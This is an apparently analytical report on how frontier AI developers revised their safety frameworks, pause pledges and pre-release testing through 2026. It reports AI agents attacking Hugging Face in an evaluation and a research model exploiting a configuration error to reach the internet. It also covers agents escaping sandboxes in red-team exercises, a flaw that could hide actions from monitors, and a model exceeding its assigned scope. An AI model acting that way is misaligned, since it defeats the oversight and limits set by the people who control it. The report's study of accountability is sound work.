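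Longer explanations didn't reliably disclose more changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and explained at length why the company had dropped its pause pledge, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent by the strict measure. The strict rate of silent changes was 70 per cent for prose announcements and 61 per cent for itemised changelogs, but with only eight revisions, that difference could easily be chance. The rate also didn't fall after January 2026, when California began requiring developers to justify material revisions. It was 60 per cent for the three revisions before the requirement and 67 per cent for the five after.

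Redlines work better than written summaries. Anthropic published a redline for each of five revisions, though not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu traced the next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes. The written summaries alone would have omitted two of them by the strict measure. Readers of a redline still have to pick out the important changes, because it marks trivial edits in the same way.

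Two large revisions went against the general direction. In DeepMind's move from 3.0 to 3.1, weakenings made up only 38 per cent of the changes to existing commitments. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also judged that the update improved the framework, citing a higher security standard for misuse risks and a new set of tracked capability levels, although it found the governance section thin. Meta's revision was the other exception, at 46 per cent. (A small xAI revision in December 2025 also went the other way, but it changed only four existing commitments.)

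A simple count of weakenings can also hide how much they differ in importance. One of Meta's eleven weakenings changed the response to a "high" risk rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta said so in its changelog, and the new text still requires it to reduce the risk to moderate or lower before deployment. Zhu's totals count this change the same as Microsoft holding a discussion once a year instead of twice.

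### The choice of denominator

The 75 per cent figure compares weakened commitments with strengthened ones and leaves out the 173 commitments that developers added. Including those brings the table's total to 480 material changes, of which the 230 weakenings make up 48 per cent. Whether the same coding shows that most changes were weakenings therefore depends on whether additions are counted. Weakenings were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions if additions are excluded, and in six if they are included.

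Whether to count additions depends on the question. An assessment of whether developers keep their existing promises should leave them out, because a new promise about governance doesn't restore an old one about outside testing. Additions do matter to whether the whole document now requires more, but they should be counted with caution. Zhu's definition of a commitment includes statements that a developer "may" do something, so some of the 173 additions may not be firm duties. Meta contributed 57 of them, and without its revision, weakenings would be 55 per cent of all material changes. Naver's additions are probably overcounted, because only an English summary of its 2024 framework is still public.

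By the table's count, the earlier versions in the twelve comparisons contained 536 commitments. At the next revision, about 43 per cent of them got weaker, 14 per cent got stronger and 43 per cent stayed the same. This breakdown is probably the most useful measure of erosion because it shows how often existing commitments survived unchanged, though it gives every commitment equal weight.

The silent rate has a similar problem. If a changelog contains one vague line about security, an assessor who splits the security promises into three will count three partly announced changes instead of one. Zhu tested this by grouping the changes by document section, which left 170 units. The strict rate fell from 64 to 49 per cent and the lenient rate from 30 to 20 per cent. An assessor comparing two developers should therefore split their documents equally finely.

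Researchers can also use the released coding sheet to count weakenings separately for three of the five norms, since Zhu's categories of third-party involvement, disclosure and the consequences of test results roughly match them. Some counts would be small, because only 20 material changes concerned third parties.

### How far to trust the coding

Language models did much of the coding, and Zhu was the only human who checked it. One of Anthropic's Claude models made the first pass through 710 rows, one for each commitment traced or added. Zhu then adjudicated some of the rows, ran the first pass three more times and re-examined 249 rows where at least one run disagreed with the codes. Anthropic is also one of the developers in the study, and its two revisions account for about a third of all material changes. A check by independent human coders would be valuable, and Zhu has released the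 materials they would need.

Correcting the codes slightly lowered the share of weakenings, from 77 to 75 per cent, and the strict rate, from 67 to 64 per cent. The lenient rate fell much further, from 53 to 30 per cent, mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The lenient rate is therefore much less settled than the direction of change.

Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments. Zhu measured their agreement with the final codes using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. They scored at least 0.92 on whether a change was material and which way it went. Their scores on whether the developer had announced the change were only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was "announced"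 or "partly announced."

The intervals around the main results are probably too narrow as well. They were calculated as if each change were independent evidence, but many changes come from the same revision and the same few drafters. No one has a comparable figure for, say, accounting or nuclear safety standards, so it isn't clear whether 64 per cent is unusually high. A silent change may also mean only that the changelog's author thought it was minor, so it doesn't prove that the company meant to hide anything.

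### Close reading and running logs

*Silent Revision* is most useful for showing how common changes are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is more useful for showing how wording weakens, because it sets out the old and new text for two companies that revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI's draft committed it to having external red teams test its safeguards. By August, xAI said only that it "may" give outside teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but later said only that it "may" do so.

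DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0. It replaced a list of the evidence it would use to monitor models after release, such as misuse incidents and continued testing, with the phrase "post-market monitoring". It had said it "will" update safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and changed this to "may" update them if necessary. It also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.0 also lets DeepMind justify deployment by comparing the added risk with that of its competitors' models.

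One of DeepMind's thresholds shows why an assessor should compare the full wording of each version. In version 2.0, the threshold applied to models that could speed up AI research, or already had, so that progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, whose definitions DeepMind's announcement described as "sharpened", refers only to "historical rates", and both studies note the loss of a number that outsiders could check. The opening words also changed, from "Can or has been used" to "Has been used", as Zhu reproduces the new text. On a literal reading, a model that could greatly accelerate research would no longer reach the threshold until someone had used it that way.

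The selected examples can't show how typical these changes were, since the study chose them to explain why scores had fallen. Zhu's count of the same revisions is more balanced. For xAI between February and August, it records 17 weakenings, 10 strengthenings and 7 additions. The two studies agree on the main direction, but close reading alone would miss the improvements. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* also cautions that public wording and internal practice may change separately. A company could tighten its procedures while simplifying the document it publishes.

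A running log can pick up changes sooner than an academic study. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and campaigns for responsible development, keeps one called the AI Policy Watchtower. It records apparent violations of company policies and edits to them, including unannounced edits. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sorts the project's cases by whether companies evaded their rules, ignored them or changed them.

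Combining the log with a version comparison can connect a breach to a later revision. In August 2025, xAI set a limit on dishonesty, under which a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models state things they don't believe. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Zhu's comparison shows that xAI's June 2026 framework replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk. An assessor who looked only at breaches or only at documents would have missed either the release or the deletion, though the sequence doesn't prove that one caused the other.

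The Watchtower can't be used to work out how often promises change, because nobody has counted the promises that stayed the same or the changes its staff didn't log. Its choice of cases also reflects the concerns of a campaigning organisation. It is most useful as a source of leads, and an assessor should check each one against the old and new versions of the commitment.

### Catching a replaced file

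A developer can also change a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file at the same web address or under the same version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as spelling corrections, but Meta's were more serious. By 28 March 2025, Meta had replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a different text also labelled 1.1. The original covered models that would "match or" exceed the most capable ones available. The replacement omitted "match or", so a model that only equalled the frontier fell outside its scope. Meta also reworded the condition for withholding a model from release. Because both texts have the same label, a citation to version 1.1 doesn't show which set of commitments it refers to.

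To catch unannounced edits, an assessor should regularly download each framework and compute a hash of every copy. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. If the hash has changed but the version label hasn't, the developer has replaced the file. Internet Archive captures can then narrow down when it happened.

Exporting a document again can change the file's hash even when every promise stays the same, so the assessor should extract the text from both copies and compare them line by line. Some trackers automate part of this. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a page from a commercial monitoring service, shows a scheduled capture with a hash of the extracted text. Hashing only the text avoids false alarms from formatting but can miss changes outside the visible words. For example,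 DeepMind once replaced version 2.0 to correct a link, and the link's new destination did not appear in the extracted text.

The safest approach is to keep both files and their hashes, and to cite a framework by its retrieval date as well as its version number. The assessor then codes any difference in the text the same way as an ordinary revision. If the difference is material and the developer published no explanation, the assessor should record it as an unexplained change, as Zhu does for xAI's revisions.

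## The promise to stop, and what developers did when it was tested

The promise to stop is probably the most expensive commitment in a safety framework. An extra round of testing delays a developer by days, whereas holding back a finished model loses it revenue and perhaps its position against rivals. Many other commitments depend on this promise, because a dangerous test result changes little if the developer goes ahead anyway. By early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both made the promise depend partly on what their competitors did. Later that year, both stopped some of their own work.

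### The first pledges

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. OpenAI's first framework, three months later, likewise ruled out further development of a model whose risk stayed "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 was looser from the start. If a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, DeepMind would either pause development or deployment or adopt extra protocols. In its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta stated more bluntly that it would stop development at "critical" risk and not release a model at "high" risk.

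All four companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, whose promise to stop contained no exception for what a competitor might do.

A pledge to stop needs a threshold that the developer defines before a model reaches it. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reported that the policy then in force had broad capability thresholds for the fourth level, but lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic had promised to define first. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had therefore changed the obligation several months before the release that would have tested it, and an assessor who compared the release only with the current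 policy would have found no breach.

### How competitors entered the text

In April 2025, OpenAI attached four conditions to its new clause on adjusting safeguards after a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first:

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed
- acknowledge publicly that it was making an adjustment
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
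- keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably meaning more protective than the rival's

Outsiders could check the second condition, since an unannounced adjustment by OpenAI would plainly breach it. The third condition is weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous system with poor safeguards, a second such system may add little to the overall risk. This makes the condition easier to meet in the situation that triggers the clause. Fortune reported criticism of the clause soon after its publication, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

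Anthropic went further in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer hold back a model it could not make safe enough if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's condition depends on something a rival has done, which other people can usually see, whereas Anthropic's depends on its own judgment of its position in the race. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", which was still there in July in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

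Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions of its policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But those versions required it to pause unless it first changed the policy, whereas version 3.0 lets it go ahead without a change.

In place of the old pledge, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety goals, and Risk Reports, some of which outside reviewers examine. It also lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, separately from what it promises to do alone. These documents give the public more information about risk and set deadlines for Anthropic to meet. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of its roadmap goals, which were to launch a set of ambitious research projects and to finish an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.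 Missing either goal would not have stopped a training run.

Google DeepMind and Meta made smaller changes. Version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework lets the company weigh a model's added risk against that of competitors' models. Meta's change doesn't mention competitors and may alter little in practice.

| Developer | First pledge | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Restraint depends on a significant lead (February 2026) |
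| OpenAI | No further development at "critical" risk (2023) | May adjust requirements after a rival's unsafe release, on four conditions (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Hold development or deployment, or adopt extra protocols (2024) | May compare a model's added risk with that of rivals' models (September 2025) |
| Meta | Stop development at "critical", do not release at "high" (2025) | Deploy at "high" once mitigations reduce the risk to moderate (version 2) |

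### Whether a lone pause does any good

Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments had not seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

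The strength of this argument depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. On those figures, a developer could stop for two weeks and stay near the front, but a year's pause would probably put it behind its American rivals and perhaps some Chinese ones. Anthropic's argument is therefore a good objection to an open-ended pause, including the 2023 pledge, which set no maximum length, but it is much weaker against a short pause with a stated purpose.

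It also assumes that rivals who pull ahead would be less careful. That may be true of some, but any developer can believe it about all the others, and if they all do, each has a reason to keep going.

Critics reply that a promise that lapses under competition does not restrain companies when restraint is most needed. A company far ahead of its rivals has time to wait and little reason to cut corners. The pressure to cut corners is greater in a close race, which is when a "significant lead" condition suspends the promise. If two developers at the frontier both adopted the condition, at most one could be bound at any time, and neither would be bound while they were level. Amodei's own estimate of the gaps between companies suggests that they are level, or nearly so, most of the time.

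The critics' reply has a weakness too, because an unconditional promise also restrains nothing if its author rewrites it under pressure, and Anthropic rewrote its promise after 29 months. A modest promise that the company keeps could be worth more than a strict one that it drops. But the new wording makes it harder for outsiders to argue that Anthropic has to stop. Under the old wording, they only had to show that a model had reached a threshold without the required safeguards. Now they would also have to show that Anthropic was significantly ahead, using information that mostly belongs to Anthropic and its competitors.

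A promise to stop if the others stop too would avoid much of the problem, because it could bind every company at once, including those that are evenly matched. Each company would need a way to see what the others were doing, which none of the 2023 pledges provided.

### The pauses of 2026

The first large test came in the summer. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. By August, OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra, its next flagship model, might reach "Critical", the highest level in its framework, for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept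 its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards.

OpenAI also stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or reach the internet, and then let individual workloads resume after checking them. In mid-August, a significant number were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI said the tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

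Whether OpenAI was following a rule depends on which part of the pause one looks at. Its framework requires safeguards during the development of a model at the Critical level, as well as before its release. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach* attributes the hold on some Astra training and evaluation to evidence about that level. That hold came closer than any other 2026 pause to the kind of stop that developers had promised in 2023, and OpenAI imposed it before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. But the two-week pause also covered other models, and it followed an incident. OpenAI decided how long the pause would last and what would count as secure enough to resume.

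One new rule did require people to stop work. OpenAI automatically monitors training and evaluations in which models use tools, if the models are at or above the level of Sol, an earlier model. If the monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The rule applies to single runs rather than whole models, but it is more precise than most of the original pledges because it specifies a trigger, a deadline and a default of pausing.

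Anthropic paused some work in the same period. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. Anthropic appears to have paused this work at its own discretion too, and version 3.0 no longer contained a general pause rule.

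OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time the company suspended training of its most capable models, along with evaluation and internal use that involved tools. It resumed on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet by finding unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses before resuming, and that the agents had found no easy route to the internet that they could exploit while hiding from its monitors.

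The public learned of the restart three weeks later, when OpenAI announced it on 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several other vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI therefore decided by itself when to stop and when it was safe to start again.

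On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope it was given. Neither account mentions a framework threshold. The halt probably had the most direct commercial cost of OpenAI's decisions in 2026, and it seems to have rested on the judgement of the company's own staff.

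Anthropic followed in November with a pause that no incident had prompted, delaying the pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported that Anthropic had also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and had recently paused the general release of new ones. The company used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

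| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Rule or discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack; evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment; some Astra work | Two weeks; longer for the largest run and some Astra work | Partly a framework threshold, partly discretion |
| Anthropic, August | Followed disclosure of its own test incidents | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Apparently discretion |
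| OpenAI, September | Research model reached the internet | Training of the most capable models, and related work with tools | 11 days | Discretion |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Public release | No end date given | Apparently discretion |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; a new internal standard | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Discretion |

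These episodes are evidence against the simplest account of decline, in which developers drop the promise and then stop restraining themselves. Anthropic paused more visibly after it gave up the pledge than it had while the pledge was in force. The episodes also weaken the claim that a company can't stop alone without serious commercial harm. OpenAI launched Astra within weeks of its August pause. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the November delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had listed less than two weeks earlier, but investors evidently did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

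The pauses were small compared with the pace of the work, though. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic had stopped all progress for six weeks, it would have made as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as in 92 weeks at the old rate. The real delay slowed the company by less, because it covered only pretraining.

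A company that holds back for commercial reasons can also look cautious. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in the week its leaders were discussing a voluntary slowdown. The company did so because heavy use of Astra had strained its computing capacity, and it was open about that reason. An assessor should still ask whether a developer that delays a model for safety had the capacity to launch it anyway.

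### From "I will stop" to "we should all slow down"

While the companies were pausing separately, people inside them began to argue for slowing down together. Employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. By 11 September, according to Siddiqui, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement would be hard to reach. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published the most prominent statement of the idea, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which linked to the employees' letter.

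Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control. The Hugging Face attack had also shown how a group of agents could go badly wrong, and he feared that a more capable group could do enormous damage within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination in the second were legally difficult and would need government support.

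He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also wrote that proposals to pause or slow AI had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. This fits awkwardly with the pause pledge that his own company, Anthropic, made that year, though the two can be reconciled. Anyone proposing a general moratorium has to explain what researchers will do with the time, whereas under Anthropic's pledge they would use it to finish the missing safeguards. Still, the proposal had changed a lot, from stopping one company at a particular point to slowing several companies by an amount still to be agreed.

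Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

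Mark Zuckerberg was the main sceptic among the chief executives. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and that he had cited Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position is closer in form to the 2023 pledges than Amodei's, because it leaves each company to hold back its own unsafe models. But it lacks the pledges' fixed thresholds, so the public would have to trust Meta's judgement.

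Other critics doubted the people making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that preserved every company's position would benefit whichever company was ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of leading the field to draw other companies towards better practices. He argues that this strategy also makes them race faster, and he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

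The September proposal barely passed the test that separates a norm from a moral principle. It named the actors, but "slow the pace" was too vague for anyone to identify a violator. By the end of November, both leading companies had tried to specify the action more precisely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation. One was a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and he recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Another would let the law block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is very close to Anthropic's 2023 pledge, except that Amodei now wants a government to impose it on everyone.

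Anthropic immediately adopted its own waiting period of 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei recommends for the industry. Amodei said the company might lengthen it over time. The gap is a rough indication of how much less restraint Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone than it thinks safety requires.

OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports OpenAI's complaint that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that a company that slows down alone can't tell whether others are doing the same. The suggested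 yardstick combines perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, with other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some kinds of improvement. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

The norm has shifted, though further at Anthropic than elsewhere. Anthropic no longer accepts a general duty to stop alone, and argues for a duty that binds everyone. OpenAI still has a threshold in its framework and acted on it in August, but it too now asks for shared limits, which Meta has not done. In the terms scholars use for disputes over norms, Anthropic is challenging the validity of the one-company duty while affirming a collective duty that nobody yet enforces. The old promise has therefore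 lapsed before its replacement has taken effect.

Both leading companies still say they would stop in some circumstances. Amodei wrote that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that took control away from humanity. These are strong statements, but they depend on what a company's leaders believe, whereas the 2023 pledges depended on test results and safeguards that outsiders could at least ask to see.

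Anthropic has made one specific promise that outsiders can check. Amodei said the company would extend its pretraining delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January 2027. If training starts on time, Anthropic could help outsiders judge whether it kept this promise by publishing the standard it had set and showing that it met it.

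## Checking whether models are tested before release

A pledge to stop after a dangerous test result has little force if the developer never runs the test, or runs it when the model is already in use. Nearly every large developer claims to test its models, so an assessor has to find out when the tests took place, who else took part and how much they could see. The most practical way is to keep a release log, a spreadsheet with one row for each frontier model.

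### Building a release log

Each row has seven fields:

- the release date, with a separate date for any preview
- the date of the system card
- the dangerous-capability tests that the developer reports
- the external testers it names
- the length of their access, as a first and a last day
- the depth of their access
- the date of first internal deployment

Anyone can fill in the first two fields from announcements and Internet Archive captures. The system card supplies the third, but outsiders usually have only the developer's word that it ran the tests as described. The names of external testers are easier to confirm, because many testers publish their own accounts. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model. Apollo, which tests models for deception, keeps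 a public list of its work, *Scheming research*, where an assessor can look for a matching entry.

It is harder to establish how long testers had access to a model and how much access they had, because they usually sign confidentiality agreements. The best evidence comes from testers who publish exact dates and describe what they received. Outsiders rely almost entirely on the company for the date it first deployed a model internally, because they don't see the model go into use.

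Rough levels are enough to measure the depth of testers' access. At the lowest level, testers send prompts to a nearly finished model through an API, a connection between their software and the developer's. At the next level, they also get versions without safeguards and can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. At the third level, they also see training data and internal documents. At the highest level, they work inside the company's systems and talk to its staff much as employees do.

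To qualify for the log below, a model had to be among its developer's leading general-purpose or reasoning models at release, and public sources had to date its system card or some of its outside testing. Most of the recent testing periods come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, in which miclchen collected them from system cards and testers' reports. A dash marks a field with no established entry and doesn't mean that no testing took place. The lists of tests and testers are not exhaustive. The log has no column for first internal deployment because every entry would be a dash.

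| Model | Release | System card or equivalent | Dangers tested | Outside testers | Length and depth of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | Same day | Self-replication, cyber, weapons | ARC Evals, now METR | About six months for testing as a whole |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | Biology, cyber, persuasion, autonomy | METR, Apollo | After the text-only release |
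| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | Same day | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 February 2025 | Same day | Weapons, cyber, autonomy | METR | Mostly a single week |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025, as an experimental version | Mid-April 2025 | – | – | – |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | Same day | Biology, cyber, self-improvement | US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs | Early and final versions; METR considered its time limited |
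| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | August 2025 | Biology, chemistry, cyber | – | – |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Same day | Autonomy, scheming, biology, cyber | METR, SecureBio, Irregular | METR: 28 days before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 29 September 2025 | Same day | Weapons, cyber, autonomy | UK institute | Seven days before release |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | – | Biology | SecureBio | Eight days; two pre-release versions |
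| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Mid-2026, after a preview | 9 July 2026 | Autonomy, deception, sabotage | METR, Apollo | METR: API, a version without guardrails, chain of thought |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September 2026 | – | – | METR | Before release; length not established |

This sample can't show what share of frontier models developers test, because it favours models that someone outside the company tested and wrote about. That is why OpenAI and Anthropic account for nine of the twelve rows. The sample also can't show that Google, Meta and xAI give fewer outside testers access, only that an outsider can establish little about these companies from the same kinds of source.

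The log is better at revealing problems of timing. In three of the nine rows with exact release dates before 2026, the system card came after the model, by about twelve weeks for GPT-4o and several weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The log also needs dates for outside testing. METR and Apollo tested GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released its text-only version, so a "yes" in the external-testing column would hide the fact that this testing came after the release.

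### How much time testers get

The best-known evidence of decline is now more than a year old. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate some new models, compared with months previously. A GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers had six months before that model's release in 2023. METR also complained publicly about how little time it had to test o3 and o4-mini, which were from the same generation of models. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said this work was rushed compared with its work on the earlier o1, and that more effort might have drawn out higher scores.

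The testing periods reported since then show no steady trend. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results 22 days later. OpenAI released the model six days after that. METR had about two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released that November. The UK institute had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests for biological risks, spent eight days on GPT-5.5 in April 2026. All these periods are far shorter than six months, but the one in 2026 was no shorter than the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

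Comparing six months with eight days also exaggerates the fall, because the GPT-4 figure covers the whole period available for testing, while SecureBio's covers one organisation running one group of evaluations. A developer could test a model for three months and still give each outside group a week. The log should therefore record, where possible, both the time from the first outside access to release and the time each tester spent working.

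More recent accounts suggest that testing time is still shrinking. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published shortly after the Hugging Face attack, some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also said they often share a single API connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. The number of days is therefore a poor measure of access, because a week with a heavily restricted connection may allow less testing than two days with an unrestricted one. Axios doesn't identify the developers or models the testers meant, so these statements aren't enough for an entry in the log.

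Testing may get shorter because developers are rushing or because they have become more efficient. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Software can run thousands of test tasks in parallel overnight, and teams can reuse many of the tests they built for one model on the next. OpenAI described the evaluation period for GPT-5.6 as its most extensive yet, combining human red-teaming with large-scale automated tests.

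A small change in the model may also justify a shorter test. METR had already judged that incremental improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain severe risks, so for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it mainly had to check whether the new model was such an improvement. METR concluded that it was. This is a legitimate way to save time, but it depends on the developer telling testers about any important change in how it trained the model.

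Automation helps least with the parts of testing that need judgement. Researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A short testing period is more worrying if the testers say they ran out of time, as METR did with o3. An assessor should record such statements next to the dates and give them more weight than the number of days.

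### What outside testers can see and say

At least some testers got deeper access between 2023 and 2026. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that testers of GPT-5 had received early versions and selected internal results. Biology and cyber testers could compare versions with and without safeguards, and several groups could read the chain of thought. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also received OpenAI's updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

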